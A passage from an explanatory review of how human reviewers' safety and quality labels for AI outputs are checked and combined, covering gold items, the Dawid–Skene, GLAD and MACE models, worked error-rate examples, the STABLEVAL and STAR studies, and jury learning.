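| Inattention | Label often changes | Scattered errors | Still erratic |
| Misreading the task | Label usually stays the same | The same error each time | Little change until someone corrects the misreading |
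| Ambiguous rubric | Label usually stays the same | Correct | Disagreement shrinks |
| Different values | Label usually stays the same | Correct | Labels may agree, but personal views still differ |

For DICES, a good easy item would pair an offensive user message with a plainly safe reply. The last column requires asking reviewers both what the rule requires and what they themselves think. Without the second question, a reviewer who follows a rule they dislike would seem to have changed their mind. A short reason for each disputed label would also help, even if people's accounts of their own decisions are imperfect.

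Claims about groups or clinical orientations need several reviewers from each. Ideally, researchers would record each reviewer's orientation before the work starts and predict which items will divide the reviewers. Jafari and colleagues recommend that future studies declare reviewers' orientations in advance, which would make their own explanation much easier to test.

Re-reviewing every item would be expensive, so a team would probably re-review only the disputed ones. Some of these are disputed only because a reviewer made a mistake, and agreement on them will rise the second time even if the rubric stays the same. To measure the effect of a clearer rule, the team should split the disputed items at random, re-review one half with the old wording and the other half with the new wording, and compare agreement between the two.

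## How can a reviewer's reliability be estimated without an answer key?

If a team knows how often each reviewer makes mistakes, and what kinds, it can retrain some reviewers and give more weight to others' labels. The simplest way to measure these error rates is to test reviewers on items with known answers. When there are no such items, statistical models can estimate them from the pattern of agreement among reviewers, if certain assumptions hold.

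### Gold items

A team can mix gold items, whose labels were fixed in advance, into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer labels correctly. *TeachPro* (2026) used a related practice when building a dataset of student comments about teachers. Its two reviewers scored a set of standard samples after every 50 comments to keep their judgement from shifting.

A safety reviewer needs at least two scores, because missing harm and raising a false alarm are different mistakes. The catch rate is the share of harmful items the reviewer labels harmful, and the clearance rate is the share of safe items the reviewer labels safe. Only harmful gold items can be used to estimate the catch rate. If a reviewer catches 9 out of 10, a 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 60% to 98%. If harm is as rare among the gold items as in ordinary traffic, say 5%, the team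 needs 200 gold items to get those 10 harmful ones. Someone has to label all 200 carefully, and then every reviewer has to label them too.

Small counts also exaggerate the differences between reviewers. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) cites a study in which 1,324 trained evaluators each rated four ten-minute classroom videos. Their accuracy was high overall but varied considerably between evaluators. Some of that variation would appear even if all the evaluators were equally good. If each video called for a single right-or-wrong judgement and every evaluator had a 90% chance of getting it right, about 66% of them would get all four right and the rest would miss at least one.

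Reviewers may also recognise gold items and take more care over them than over their other work. The items are easiest to recognise when they repeat or arrive at fixed intervals, as in TeachPro. Recognition does no harm if the items are meant to remind reviewers of the standard, but it makes the scores a poor guide to everyday accuracy.

Finally, the gold labels may be wrong. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) describes gold standards as often biased and almost always noisy. If 10% of the gold labels are wrong, a reviewer who is always right will score 90%, while a reviewer who makes exactly the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels will score 100%.

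### Scoring reviewers by agreement

One way to estimate a reviewer's reliability without an answer key is to compare their judgements with other reviewers'. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents software that scores each reviewer by combining their average agreement with others and their agreement with themselves on repeated items. Agreement with a reliable reviewer counts for more, so the software recalculates everyone's score until the scores stop changing.

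In a project on Chinese news, the team replaced a low-scoring reviewer with a high-scoring one. Average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.396 to 0.465. This is limited evidence that the labels improved, because removing the person who agrees least with the others will usually raise average agreement, even if that person was right. A single score also doesn't show whether a reviewer misses harm or reports it too often.

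### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method for estimating reviewers' reliability without an answer key comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their model assumes that every item has one hidden true label and that each reviewer has their own table of error rates.

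Let $z_i$ be the true label of item $i$ and $\mu_c$ the share of all items whose true label is $c$. In reviewer $r$'s table, the entry $\pi_r[c,o]$ is the probability that $r$ records label $o$ when the true label is $c$. Each row adds up to 1, so with only two labels, harmful and safe, the catch rate and the clearance rate determine the whole table.

The model also assumes that, once the true label is given, reviewers make their mistakes independently. If $R_i$ is the set of reviewers who judged item $i$ and $y_{ir}$ is the label that $r$ gave it, the probability of all the recorded labels is

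$$L(\mu,\pi)=\prod_i \; \sum_c \; \mu_c \prod_{r\in R_i} \pi_r[c,\,y_{ir}]$$

In this likelihood, the inner product is the probability of the labels on one item if its true label were $c$. The sum adds these probabilities over the possible true labels, weighted by how common each label is, and the outer product multiplies the results for all the items. Fitting the model means finding the shares and error tables that maximize $L$.

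### One transcript worked through

Suppose for now that we know the error rates of three new reviewers. A catches 90% of harmful outputs and clears 95% of safe ones. B and C each catch 60% and clear 90%. A labels a transcript harmful, while B and C label it safe, so the majority label is safe.

If the transcript is harmful, A was right and the other two missed the harm, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is safe, A raised a false alarm and the other two were right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405. So these labels are about 3.6 times as likely for a harmful transcript as for a safe one.

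Whether the transcript is probably harmful also depends on how common harm is. If 10% of outputs are harmful, the probability of harm is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.144}{0.10 \times 0.144 + 0.90 \times 0.0405} = \frac{0.0144}{0.0509} \approx 28\%$$

If 30% are harmful, the same calculation gives 0.0432 / 0.0716, or about 60%, which reverses the majority's verdict. The verdict changes when about 22% are harmful.

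The same error rates give a probability for every other combination of labels.

| A | B and C | Majority vote | Probability of harm if 10% of outputs are harmful | Probability of harm if 30% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Both harmful | Harmful | 99% | Over 99% |
| Harmful | One harmful, one safe | Harmful | 84% | 95% |
| Harmful | Both safe | Safe | 28% | 60% |
| Safe | Both harmful | Harmful | 30% | 62% |
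| Safe | One harmful, one safe | Safe | 3% | 11% |
| Safe | Both safe | Safe | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The fourth row shows the opposite reversal. Two "harmful" labels from B and C outweigh one "safe" label from A when 30% of outputs are harmful, but not when 10% are. The method therefore doesn't always follow the best reviewer. At 10%, it sides with A in the fourth row and against A in the third, because a "harmful" verdict requires stronger evidence when harm is rare.

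### Finding the error rates

In practice, we don't know the reviewers' error rates in advance, so expectation–maximisation (EM) estimates them together with the true labels. It starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote on each item. It then counts each reviewer's mistakes against those labels to estimate their error rates, uses the error rates to recalculate the probable true labels as above, and repeats the two steps.

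The expectation step (E-step) uses the current error rates to calculate the probability $\gamma_{ic}$ that item $i$ has true label $c$:

$$\gamma_{ic}=\frac{\mu_c\prod_{r\in R_i}\pi_r[c,y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'}\mu_{c'}\prod_{r\in R_i}\pi_r[c',y_{ir}]}$$

The maximisation step (M-step) then recalculates the error rates and the shares, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities:

$$\pi_r[c,o]=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ir}=o}\gamma_{ic}}{\sum_{i:\,r\in R_i}\gamma_{ic}} \qquad\qquad \mu_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ic}$$

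Here $N$ is the number of items. Suppose the three reviewers have judged only five transcripts, and the E-step has given the transcripts probabilities of harm of 0.99, 0.84, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.00. These match rows one to four and six of the table at 10%. The probabilities add up to 2.41, so the transcripts count as 2.41 harmful ones. A labelled the first three harmful, so A's new catch rate is (0.99 + 0.84 + 0.28) / 2.41, or 88%. If B labelled the first, second and fourth harmful, B's new catch rate is (0.99 + 0.84 + 0.30) / 2.41, also 88%. B's catch rate started at 60%, so five transcripts are far too few for a stable estimate.

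The two steps repeat until the probabilities barely change. According to Zhao's university lecture *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)* (2026), this usually takes 5 to 20 rounds, and most of the progress comes in the first two or three. No round can lower the likelihood, but the process can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

Agreement rates alone can be enough to identify the most reliable reviewer. In the example with 10% harm, A agrees with B on 83% of transcripts and with C on 83%, while B and C agree on only 79%. If mistakes are independent, A agrees more with both colleagues because A is right more often. On 100 transcripts, though, chance typically shifts that four-point difference by about four points, so a team would need many hundreds of shared transcripts to be confident that A is better.

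Two reviewers are not enough because there are more unknowns than the data can determine. The unknowns are each reviewer's catch rate and clearance rate, plus the overall share of harmful items, which makes five for two reviewers. With two labels, two reviewers can produce four patterns, and since the pattern frequencies must add up to 1, only three are free to vary. Many different sets of error rates therefore fit the data equally well. Three reviewers produce eight patterns, which gives seven free frequencies for seven unknowns.

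Even with three reviewers, swapping "harmful" and "safe" in the hidden labels and reversing each reviewer's error table to match always gives a second solution with the same likelihood. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the sensible solution, but this relies on most reviewers being right more often than wrong.

Zhao tested Dawid–Skene on 80 simulated items with known true labels. Each item had three labels from a pool of four simulated reviewers, one of whom guessed at random and another of whom overused one label. Majority vote was right on 71.2% of items and Dawid–Skene on 78.8%. Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 1.2 points when the guesser was nearly as good as the others and grew to 12.4 points when the guesser was usually wrong. These figures are best read as a classroom illustration. Zhao also reports in the lecture that the methods disagreed on 12 items, with Dawid–Skene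 right on 8 and majority vote on 4, which would make the difference 5 points instead of the 7.6 implied by the accuracy figures.

### Item difficulty

Dawid–Skene gives a reviewer the same error rates on every item with the same true label. Some items are harder than others, however. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, which gives each reviewer $i$ an ability $\alpha_i$ and each item $j$ an easiness $\beta_j$. The probability of a correct label is

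$$p(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

A reviewer with an ability of 2 labels 88% of items correctly when the easiness is 1, but only 62% when it is 0.25. For a reviewer with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 53%. A reviewer with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong label. Labels from a reviewer with negative ability are still informative once they are reversed.

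Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD in a simulation with 50 reviewers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good reviewers were right on 95% of hard images and bad ones on 54%, while everyone was right on the easy ones. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper's ratio of good to bad reviewers, 25 to 1, must be the wrong way round, because a majority vote would almost never fail with 48 good reviewers out of 50 but should fail on roughly 11% of images with only 2.

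On that reading, Dawid–Skene did worse because it averages each reviewer's accuracy over easy and hard images. When errors are independent, a vote should be weighted in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that it is right, so on a hard image a good reviewer's vote should count as much as about 18 bad reviewers' votes. Averaged over all the images, the good reviewers appear to be right 97.5% of the time and the bad ones 77%, so a good reviewer's vote counts only as much as about three bad reviewers' votes. The 48 bad reviewers, who are nearly guessing on hard images, can then too easily outvote the two who can tell those images apart.

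The advantage was smaller on real data. People on Mechanical Turk gave 3,572 labels to 160 photographs of smiles, marking each smile as one of enjoyment or a social one. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.12% of photographs, compared with 71.88% for majority vote, a difference of 10 photographs. Calling every smile social would have matched on 64%. Even certified experts find this distinction hard, so their labels may contain errors too.

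Unlike Dawid–Skene, GLAD describes a reviewer with a single ability, so it can't represent someone who rarely misses harm but often raises false alarms. Han and colleagues also allow items to differ in how sharply they separate better reviewers from worse ones and in how easily someone can guess the label.

### Careless labelling

A few careless reviewers can distort results. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025) found that if apathetic or malicious voters cast 10% of the votes on an open chatbot leaderboard, they can change a model's rank by up to five places.

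Hovy and colleagues published MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a model of reviewer carelessness, in 2013. For each item, it treats a reviewer as either paying attention and giving the true label, or not paying attention and picking a label out of personal habit. The model estimates how often each reviewer is inattentive and which labels they fall back on.

With only two labels, a model of reviewer inattention is just another description of a Dawid–Skene table. Suppose reviewer B catches 60% of harmful items and clears 90% of safe ones. A reviewer who is always right when paying attention, but pays attention only half the time and otherwise says "harmful" one time in five, would have the same rates. The inattentive half of that reviewer's labels would still catch a fifth of the harmful items and clear four-fifths of the safe ones, bringing the totals to 60% and 90%. The labels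 alone can't show whether B is careless or finds the task difficult, so a high inattention estimate isn't good grounds for dismissing someone.

The two models differ when there are more labels. For a five-point severity scale, a Dawid–Skene table has 20 free numbers per reviewer, while MACE has 5. MACE therefore needs less data, but it can't represent an attentive reviewer who habitually confuses two neighbouring scores.

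### Reviewers with few labels

Suppose a new reviewer has judged two harmful transcripts and caught both. Their raw catch rate is 100%, which implies that they never miss harm. The next time they label a transcript safe, the calculated probability of harm will be zero, whatever the other reviewers say.

Partial pooling avoids this by pulling each reviewer's estimate towards the group's average, more strongly the fewer labels the reviewer has. Suppose the average catch rate is 70% and we give it the same weight as 10 extra transcripts. The new reviewer's estimate becomes (2 + 7) / (2 + 10), or 75%. The estimate for a reviewer who has caught 180 out of 200 falls only from 90% to 89%.

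A hierarchical model can estimate the weight from how much the reviewers differ, so the team doesn't have to choose the 10 itself. If reviewers with many labels all have similar error rates, a new reviewer is probably similar too, and the pull should be strong. But a new reviewer who is unusually good or bad will then look ordinary until they have judged more items.

### When the method fails

The most dangerous failure occurs when reviewers share mistakes. If C copies every label from B, C's labels add no information. At 10% prevalence, the transcript that A labelled harmful and B and C labelled safe then has a 47% probability of being harmful, rather than 28%.

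The estimated error rates would be much further off. B and C never disagree, and if their mistakes are independent, the only explanation is that neither ever makes one. The best-fitting model therefore gives both a catch rate of 100% and measures A against them. A, who actually catches 90% of harmful outputs, would appear to catch 39%. More transcripts would not help, because B and C would agree on those too.

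Reviewers who don't copy each other can still share mistakes, though to a lesser degree, if they have had the same faulty training or see only part of a conversation. Two automated graders that use the same language model may also share mistakes. Zhao lists shared training, shared prompts and collusion among crowdworkers as ways the independence assumption fails.

A Dawid–Skene model can correct one reviewer's bias by comparing that reviewer with the rest, but if most reviewers share a bias, the model will treat it as the truth. In DICES, the majority of the crowd often judged a conversation safe when the in-house experts had judged it unsafe. A model fitted to the crowd's labels would probably recover the crowd's standard, so a reviewer who applied the experts' standard would seem to raise many false alarms.

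Gold items can supply that standard, even if there are too few to test each reviewer separately. Whitehill and colleagues describe how to fix the true labels of these items in the model, so that they help estimate every reviewer's error rates. In the copying example, gold items that B and C both got wrong would rule out the solution in which they are perfect. This works only if whoever wrote the gold labels didn't make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

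Too little overlap makes it hard to distinguish stricter reviewers from worse transcripts. If one team judges Monday's transcripts, another judges Tuesday's, and the second team finds twice as much harm, you can't tell from the labels whether the second team is stricter or Tuesday's transcripts are worse unless some people or some transcripts appear in both sets. Cook and colleagues' software lets users set a minimum number of shared items and doesn't compare two reviewers who have fewer.

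The model also works only if each item has a single right label. When reviewers hold different values, an item may not have one, but the model will still produce one and count the minority's labels as errors. It would rate Expert C, the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries, much as it would rate someone who didn't read the responses. C's scores are almost useless for predicting the other two psychiatrists' scores, but that doesn't show whether C's standard is the right one.

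Even when each item has a right label, the model uses one fixed table per reviewer for the whole project, so it averages over any change in how that reviewer judges.

### Does modelling reviewers make rankings more stable?

Many evaluations use human labels to rank AI systems, but a ranking is of little use if it depends on which reviewers took part. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method meant to reduce this dependence.

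STABLEVAL is close to the Dawid–Skene model, with two changes. It adds a small constant to every cell of a reviewer's table so that no error rate is estimated as exactly zero. Because the constant is the same for every cell, this mild smoothing pulls the estimates for each reviewer towards random guessing, whereas partial pooling would pull them towards the group's average. STABLEVAL also keeps the probabilities instead of choosing the most likely label. If a safe output earns one point, the transcript with a 28% probability of harm earns 0.72 points, while a majority vote would give it a full point. A system's score is the average over all its outputs.

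The researchers measured stability by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the reviewers, ranking the systems again each time and recording how much each system's rank varied. Lower figures mean more stable rankings. They compared STABLEVAL with majority vote and with a version of Dawid–Skene that keeps only the most likely label.

| Dataset | What reviewers judged | Systems | Reviewers | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
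|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot answers is better | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | How abusive a conversation is | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | Whether the source supports a summary sentence | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | Quality of summaries of medical evidence | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL did best on one dataset, made no difference on two and did worst on one. The two results showing no difference are not very informative, because each dataset has only two systems, with clearly different scores. MSLR has 39 outputs and two reviewers, which is far too little data to estimate error rates.

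On MT-Bench, the Dawid–Skene model accounted for more than half of the improvement over majority vote, but the paper reports the three figures without confidence intervals. With all reviewers included, majority vote and STABLEVAL ranked the six systems in the same order but gave them different scores. For example, the chatbot Vicuna-13B scored 0.478 under majority vote and 0.622 under STABLEVAL.

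The way Bonagiri and colleagues adapted MT-Bench also makes the result harder to interpret. The benchmark's reviewers chose between two answers, and the researchers converted a win into "correct", a tie into "partial" and a loss into "incorrect". An answer can beat a weak opponent and lose to a strong one, so two reviewers who saw it in different pairings can give it different labels without either making a mistake. A reviewer's estimated error rates would then depend partly on which pairings they saw. The researchers tried six versions of the conversion, and only the top two systems ever changed places, but the problem remains because every version still turned each comparison into separate labels for the two answers.

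Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the true scores are known. When the researchers varied the number of labels per item, STABLEVAL and Dawid–Skene were equally stable to three decimal places, scoring 0.989 to 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Majority vote was slightly less stable, at 0.985 to 0.988. Dawid–Skene's scores were closest to the true ones in every setting. The researchers claim that STABLEVAL consistently had a smaller error than majority vote, but their detailed results show a larger one in 6 of 24 settings, including the one with only three labels per item. STABLEVAL had a clear advantage over majority vote when many reviewers were hostile, and its squared error was about a third lower when 40% of them deliberately gave bad labels.

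The paper's theoretical case against majority vote is also too strong. Its first proposition implies that a ranking cannot be perfectly stable if even one item's majority depends on a single vote, but a few reversed labels don't change a ranking if the systems' scores are far enough apart. In QAGS, each sentence had three yes-or-no labels on average and about a third of the sentences were not unanimous, so many votes must have been two to one, yet the majority-vote ranking never changed.

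These results support modelling reviewers' error rates when reviewers differ a lot and there are plenty of labels, but they give little reason to prefer STABLEVAL to the 1979 model. Stability alone is also a weak goal. Ranking systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable, and Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking can still be biased.

### When the experts are barely reliable

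*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows that labels can sometimes tell us little even when they come from well-trained experts, whom teams often turn to when they doubt crowd workers. The data come from videos of mathematics lessons in about 300 American fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms. The 63 reviewers had a background in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to calibrate their scoring. At least two of them rated each lesson on 13 criteria, such as how well the teacher explains ideas or deals with students' errors.

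Hardy measured how much of the variation in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers. This measure, called generalizability, is

$$E\rho^2=\frac{V_{\text{teacher}}}{V_{\text{teacher}}+V_{\text{lesson}}+V_{\text{segment}}+V_{\text{teacher}\times\text{reviewer}}+V_{\text{residual}}}$$

where each $V$ is the variation due to one source. For the four criteria that Hardy examined most closely, the result was between 0.09 and 0.15. The reviewers are not to blame for all the rest, because teachers also vary from lesson to lesson and within a lesson. But anyone who used a single rating to judge a teacher would be relying mostly on noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take about 23 to 40 ratings per teacher, each by a different reviewer on a different lesson, to reach a reliability of 0.8.

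Ordinary agreement measures were misleading about automated graders trained on these labels. The correlation between two human reviewers' scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the criterion. The correlation between a grader's scores and a human's ranged from 0.33 to 0.57 and was higher than the correlation between two humans on all 13 criteria, so by this standard the graders were better than human experts.

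This is less impressive than it sounds, because reviewers' ratings contain a good deal of personal noise. For teachers' explanations, two reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.27. A grader that captured only what the reviewers have in common could therefore correlate with one of them at up to √0.27, or 0.52. The graders reached 0.46 on this criterion, yet their generalizability was zero. Hardy suggests they had picked up patterns of speech that go with high scores but are not specific to good explanations.

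To separate reviewers' habits from the quality of the lessons, Hardy used a hierarchical rater model. Like Dawid–Skene, it assumes a hidden true score, but it describes each reviewer's table for a given criterion with just two numbers, a bias $\phi$ and a variability $\psi$. The probability of giving score $k$ when the true score is $\xi$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(k-\xi-\phi)^2}{2\psi^2}\right)$$

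If a lesson deserves a 2 on a three-point scale, a reviewer with a bias of −0.5 and a variability of 0.5 would be equally likely to give it a 1 or a 2, and would almost never give it a 3. Because the model uses so few numbers to describe each reviewer, it can work with fewer labels than a full error table needs.

Hardy also estimated each rater's bias separately for Black and White teachers, to check whether a rater was harsher towards one group when the true scores were the same. Some automated graders were harsher towards Black teachers, and GPT-based graders showed more of this bias than those trained on the classroom data. The model can reveal such a bias only where raters differ. If all the reviewers marked Black teachers down by the same amount, the model would estimate lower true scores for those teachers. Hardy warns that graders trained on labels with a shared bias will reproduce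 it.

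## How should disagreeing judgements be combined into one result?

A team that knows how often each reviewer makes mistakes still has to decide what to do with labels that disagree. There are five common approaches, each used to answer a different question.

| Approach | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | What do most reviewers think? | Missing flaws that only a minority notice |
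| Most severe label | Did anyone see a problem? | Flagging many sound items |
| Reliability weighting | Which label is most probable, given each reviewer's error rates? | Treating a shared mistake as the truth |
| Adjudication | What does a further person decide about a disputed item? | Leaving the mistakes on which reviewers agreed |
| Full distribution of labels | How widely do reviewers differ? | Mistaking errors for opinions, and leaving the decision open |

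### Majority vote or the most severe label

Suppose three reviewers check items that are either sound or flawed. Each wrongly flags 10% of the sound items and misses 40% of the flawed ones, and their mistakes are independent.

If the team takes the most severe label, one flag is enough to mark an item as flawed. A sound item passes only if all three reviewers pass it, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the team wrongly flags 27.1% of sound items. The team misses a flawed item only if all three reviewers miss it, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064, or 6.4%.

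A majority vote of three reviewers flags an item when at least two of them flag it. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound items and misses 40% of flawed ones, the vote wrongly flags a sound item with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, and misses a flawed item with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2%.

| Rule | Sound items wrongly flagged | Flawed items missed |
|---|---|---|
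| One reviewer | 10% | 40% |
| Most severe of three labels | 27.1% | 6.4% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 35.2% |
| All three must flag | 0.1% | 78.4% |

Majority vote beats a single reviewer on both counts, but it reduces missed flaws only slightly. If each reviewer missed 60% of flawed items, majority vote would raise that to 65%.

When the most severe label becomes the result, an item is more likely to be flagged if more people review it. Three of these reviewers would flag 27% of sound items, five would flag 41% and ten would flag 65%. A team that sends transcripts that look worrying to extra reviewers will therefore find more harm in them, even if they are no worse than the rest. OpenAI avoided this bias when it applied the rule to SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, because three people reviewed every problem.

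Both calculations assume independent mistakes. Suppose that 30% of flawed items contain something none of the three reviewers would recognise, such as a chemical step that only a specialist knows is dangerous. Each reviewer's overall miss rate stays at 40% if each independently misses one in seven of the other flawed items. Taking the most severe label then misses 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³, or 30.2%, of flawed items instead of 6.4%, and majority vote misses 33.9%.

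If false alarms are still independent, the team continues to flag 27.1% of sound items but gains very little from the stricter rule. Ten such reviewers would still miss 30% of the flaws, so the team needs someone with different knowledge to find those.

### What each mistake costs

The choice between the rules depends on how common flaws are and how much each kind of mistake costs. With independent reviewers, each flag multiplies the odds that an item is flawed by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each pass multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 = 4/9. If a share $p$ of all items is flawed and $f$ of the three reviewers flag an item, the odds are

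$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times 6^{f}\times\left(\frac{4}{9}\right)^{3-f}$$

Flagging the item is better when a miss is more than 1/odds times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows the results if 5% of items are flawed.

| Flags out of three | Probability that the item is flawed | Flag it if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 0.09 false alarms |
| 2 | 46% | 1.2 false alarms |
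| 1 | 6% | 16 false alarms |
| 0 | 0.5% | 216 false alarms |

Majority vote is therefore the best rule if a miss is between 1.2 and 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and taking the most severe label is best between 16 and 216. These limits shift with the share of flawed items. If half of all items are flawed, taking the most severe label becomes the best rule once a miss is 0.84 times as bad as a false alarm.

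Using the most severe label makes sense as a first screen when a false alarm only means that a specialist rereads a transcript, because a miss could easily be more than 16 times as bad. But it is a bad way to estimate how often a model causes harm. In a test where 5% of items are flawed, it would flag 30.4% of all items, while majority vote would flag 5.9%. Majority vote comes close to the true rate here only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

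Reliability weighting, for example with the Dawid–Skene model, extends the same calculation to reviewers with different error rates. Blind spots that reviewers share make its results less reliable too.

### Adjudication

In a common form of adjudication, two reviewers judge each item and a third person decides only where they disagree. If the third person has the same error rates and works independently, the results are the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change a decision on which the first two agree. Adjudication requires fewer labels, though. In the example with 5% flawed items, the first two reviewers disagree on 19.5% of all items, so the team needs about 2.2 labels per item instead of 3.

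A more skilled adjudicator would improve the results only for disputed items. Two of these reviewers both miss the same 16% of flawed items, and nobody looks at those again, so even an adjudicator who is never wrong would leave them undetected. The team could estimate how many flaws remain by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of items that both reviewers passed. That sample would have to be large, because only about 1 in 97 of these items is flawed.

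Published counts of how many labels adjudication changes are hard to find. Tang and colleagues documented the stage before adjudication in their 2026 study of phone agents. Their two experts could not see which model had produced an output, how the automated scorer had rated it or what the other expert had chosen, and they could mark a case as ambiguous. The agreement rates imply that the experts disagreed on 22 of 158 representative outputs and 6 of 40 borderline ones.

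A third expert then adjudicated, but the paper doesn't report how many labels changed. If the third expert settled all 28 disagreements, adjudication could have changed between 0 and 28 of each original expert's 198 labels (up to 14%). A useful count would also give the direction of each change, because ten changes from safe to unsafe and ten the other way would leave the overall rate the same.

### Matching and arbitration in STAR

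*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, tested a different approach to disagreement by changing who judged each conversation and giving the adjudicator, called an arbitrator, the earlier reviewers' reasons. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break one rule of a safety policy. Two reviewers rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings.

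The researchers matched reviewers to the subject. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When a red teamer had tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both, the reviewers belonged to that group. The researchers reasoned that members of a group are more likely to recognise how people insult it, and that the people such speech affects have a stronger claim to decide what counts as hateful.

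To measure the effect of matching, they also had people from outside the targeted group judge some of the conversations.

| Rule | Reviewers in the group who found it broken | Reviewers outside the group who found it broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant. The figures for the two rules combined are 45% and 39% in the paper's table, but 45% and 30% in its text. The 30% must be a mistake, since outsiders found each rule broken in about 41% of cases. Only 17% of the conversations had both kinds of reviewer, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations.

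Matching reviewers to the targeted group also seems to change which conversations they flag, as well as how many. People in the targeted group more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders appeared more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and to count a disclaimer in its favour.

The study can't show that the extra flags were correct, because there was no independent standard to check them against. The labels are good evidence of what members of a group find hateful, but a higher rate of flags doesn't prove that those members applied the written rule more accurately.

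If the two ratings differed by at least two steps, an arbitrator matched in the same way read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and a reason. The researchers kept all three ratings. They accepted the case for preserving disagreement on subjective questions but argued that red teaming has to produce clear recommendations.

Arbitrators usually weighed both reviewers' arguments. In one case, the chatbot had told a user who complained of racism that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator found some merit in both arguments but decided that the chatbot hadn't broken the rule, because it had rejected a stereotype introduced by the user.

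Examples like this show that arbitrators took the task seriously. But the paper doesn't report how many conversations went to arbitration or how often arbitration changed the outcome, so its effect on the results is unknown. Arbitration also misses some disagreements. If one reviewer chooses "probably not broken" and the other "probably broken", they disagree about whether the chatbot broke the rule, but their ratings are only one step apart, so no arbitrator sees the case.

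The written reasons also showed that some instructions were unclear. Reviewers disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes "promotes" them, and whether the chatbot is to blame if a user tricks it into a harmful reply. Arbitrators who settle such questions one case at a time may reach opposite answers. A developer could instead decide whether such fiction counts as promoting stereotypes, add the decision to the rubric and apply it to every conversation, including those on which both reviewers agreed.

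### Reporting by reviewer group

A team can report each group's judgements separately instead of combining them. Suppose 10 members of a religious minority and 90 other people judge the same 100 replies about that religion. On average, members flag 48% of the replies and the others flag 12%. The overall figure is 15.6%, but it would be 30% if the panel had equal numbers from each group, even with everyone's opinions unchanged. The separate figures don't depend on the panel's make-up, and they show which group objects more often.

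Figures from small groups are uncertain, however, because another ten members might flag noticeably more or fewer replies. A team that compares many groups should also expect some differences by chance. In 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, it should expect one "significant" difference even if the groups don't differ at all. Even with separate figures, the developer still has to decide whether 48% among members is too high when 12% among everyone else would be acceptable.

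### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes that decision explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how individual reviewers would rate online comments. Their data contained 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The system's operator fills a 12-seat jury by specifying jurors' traits, such as race, gender and political affiliation.

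For a new comment, the system draws many juries that fit the specification and predicts each juror's rating. It averages the ratings within each jury, then takes the median of those averages. This limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but not of errors that affect most jurors. If the median is above 1, the comment counts as toxic.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose group X would rate a comment 0.6 on average and group Y would rate it 1.5. With eight seats for X and four for Y, the average is (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.9, so the comment is judged not toxic. Moving one seat from X to Y raises the average to 0.975, which is still below the threshold. Moving a second seat raises it to 1.05, which changes the verdict to toxic. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would also reverse the original jury's verdict.

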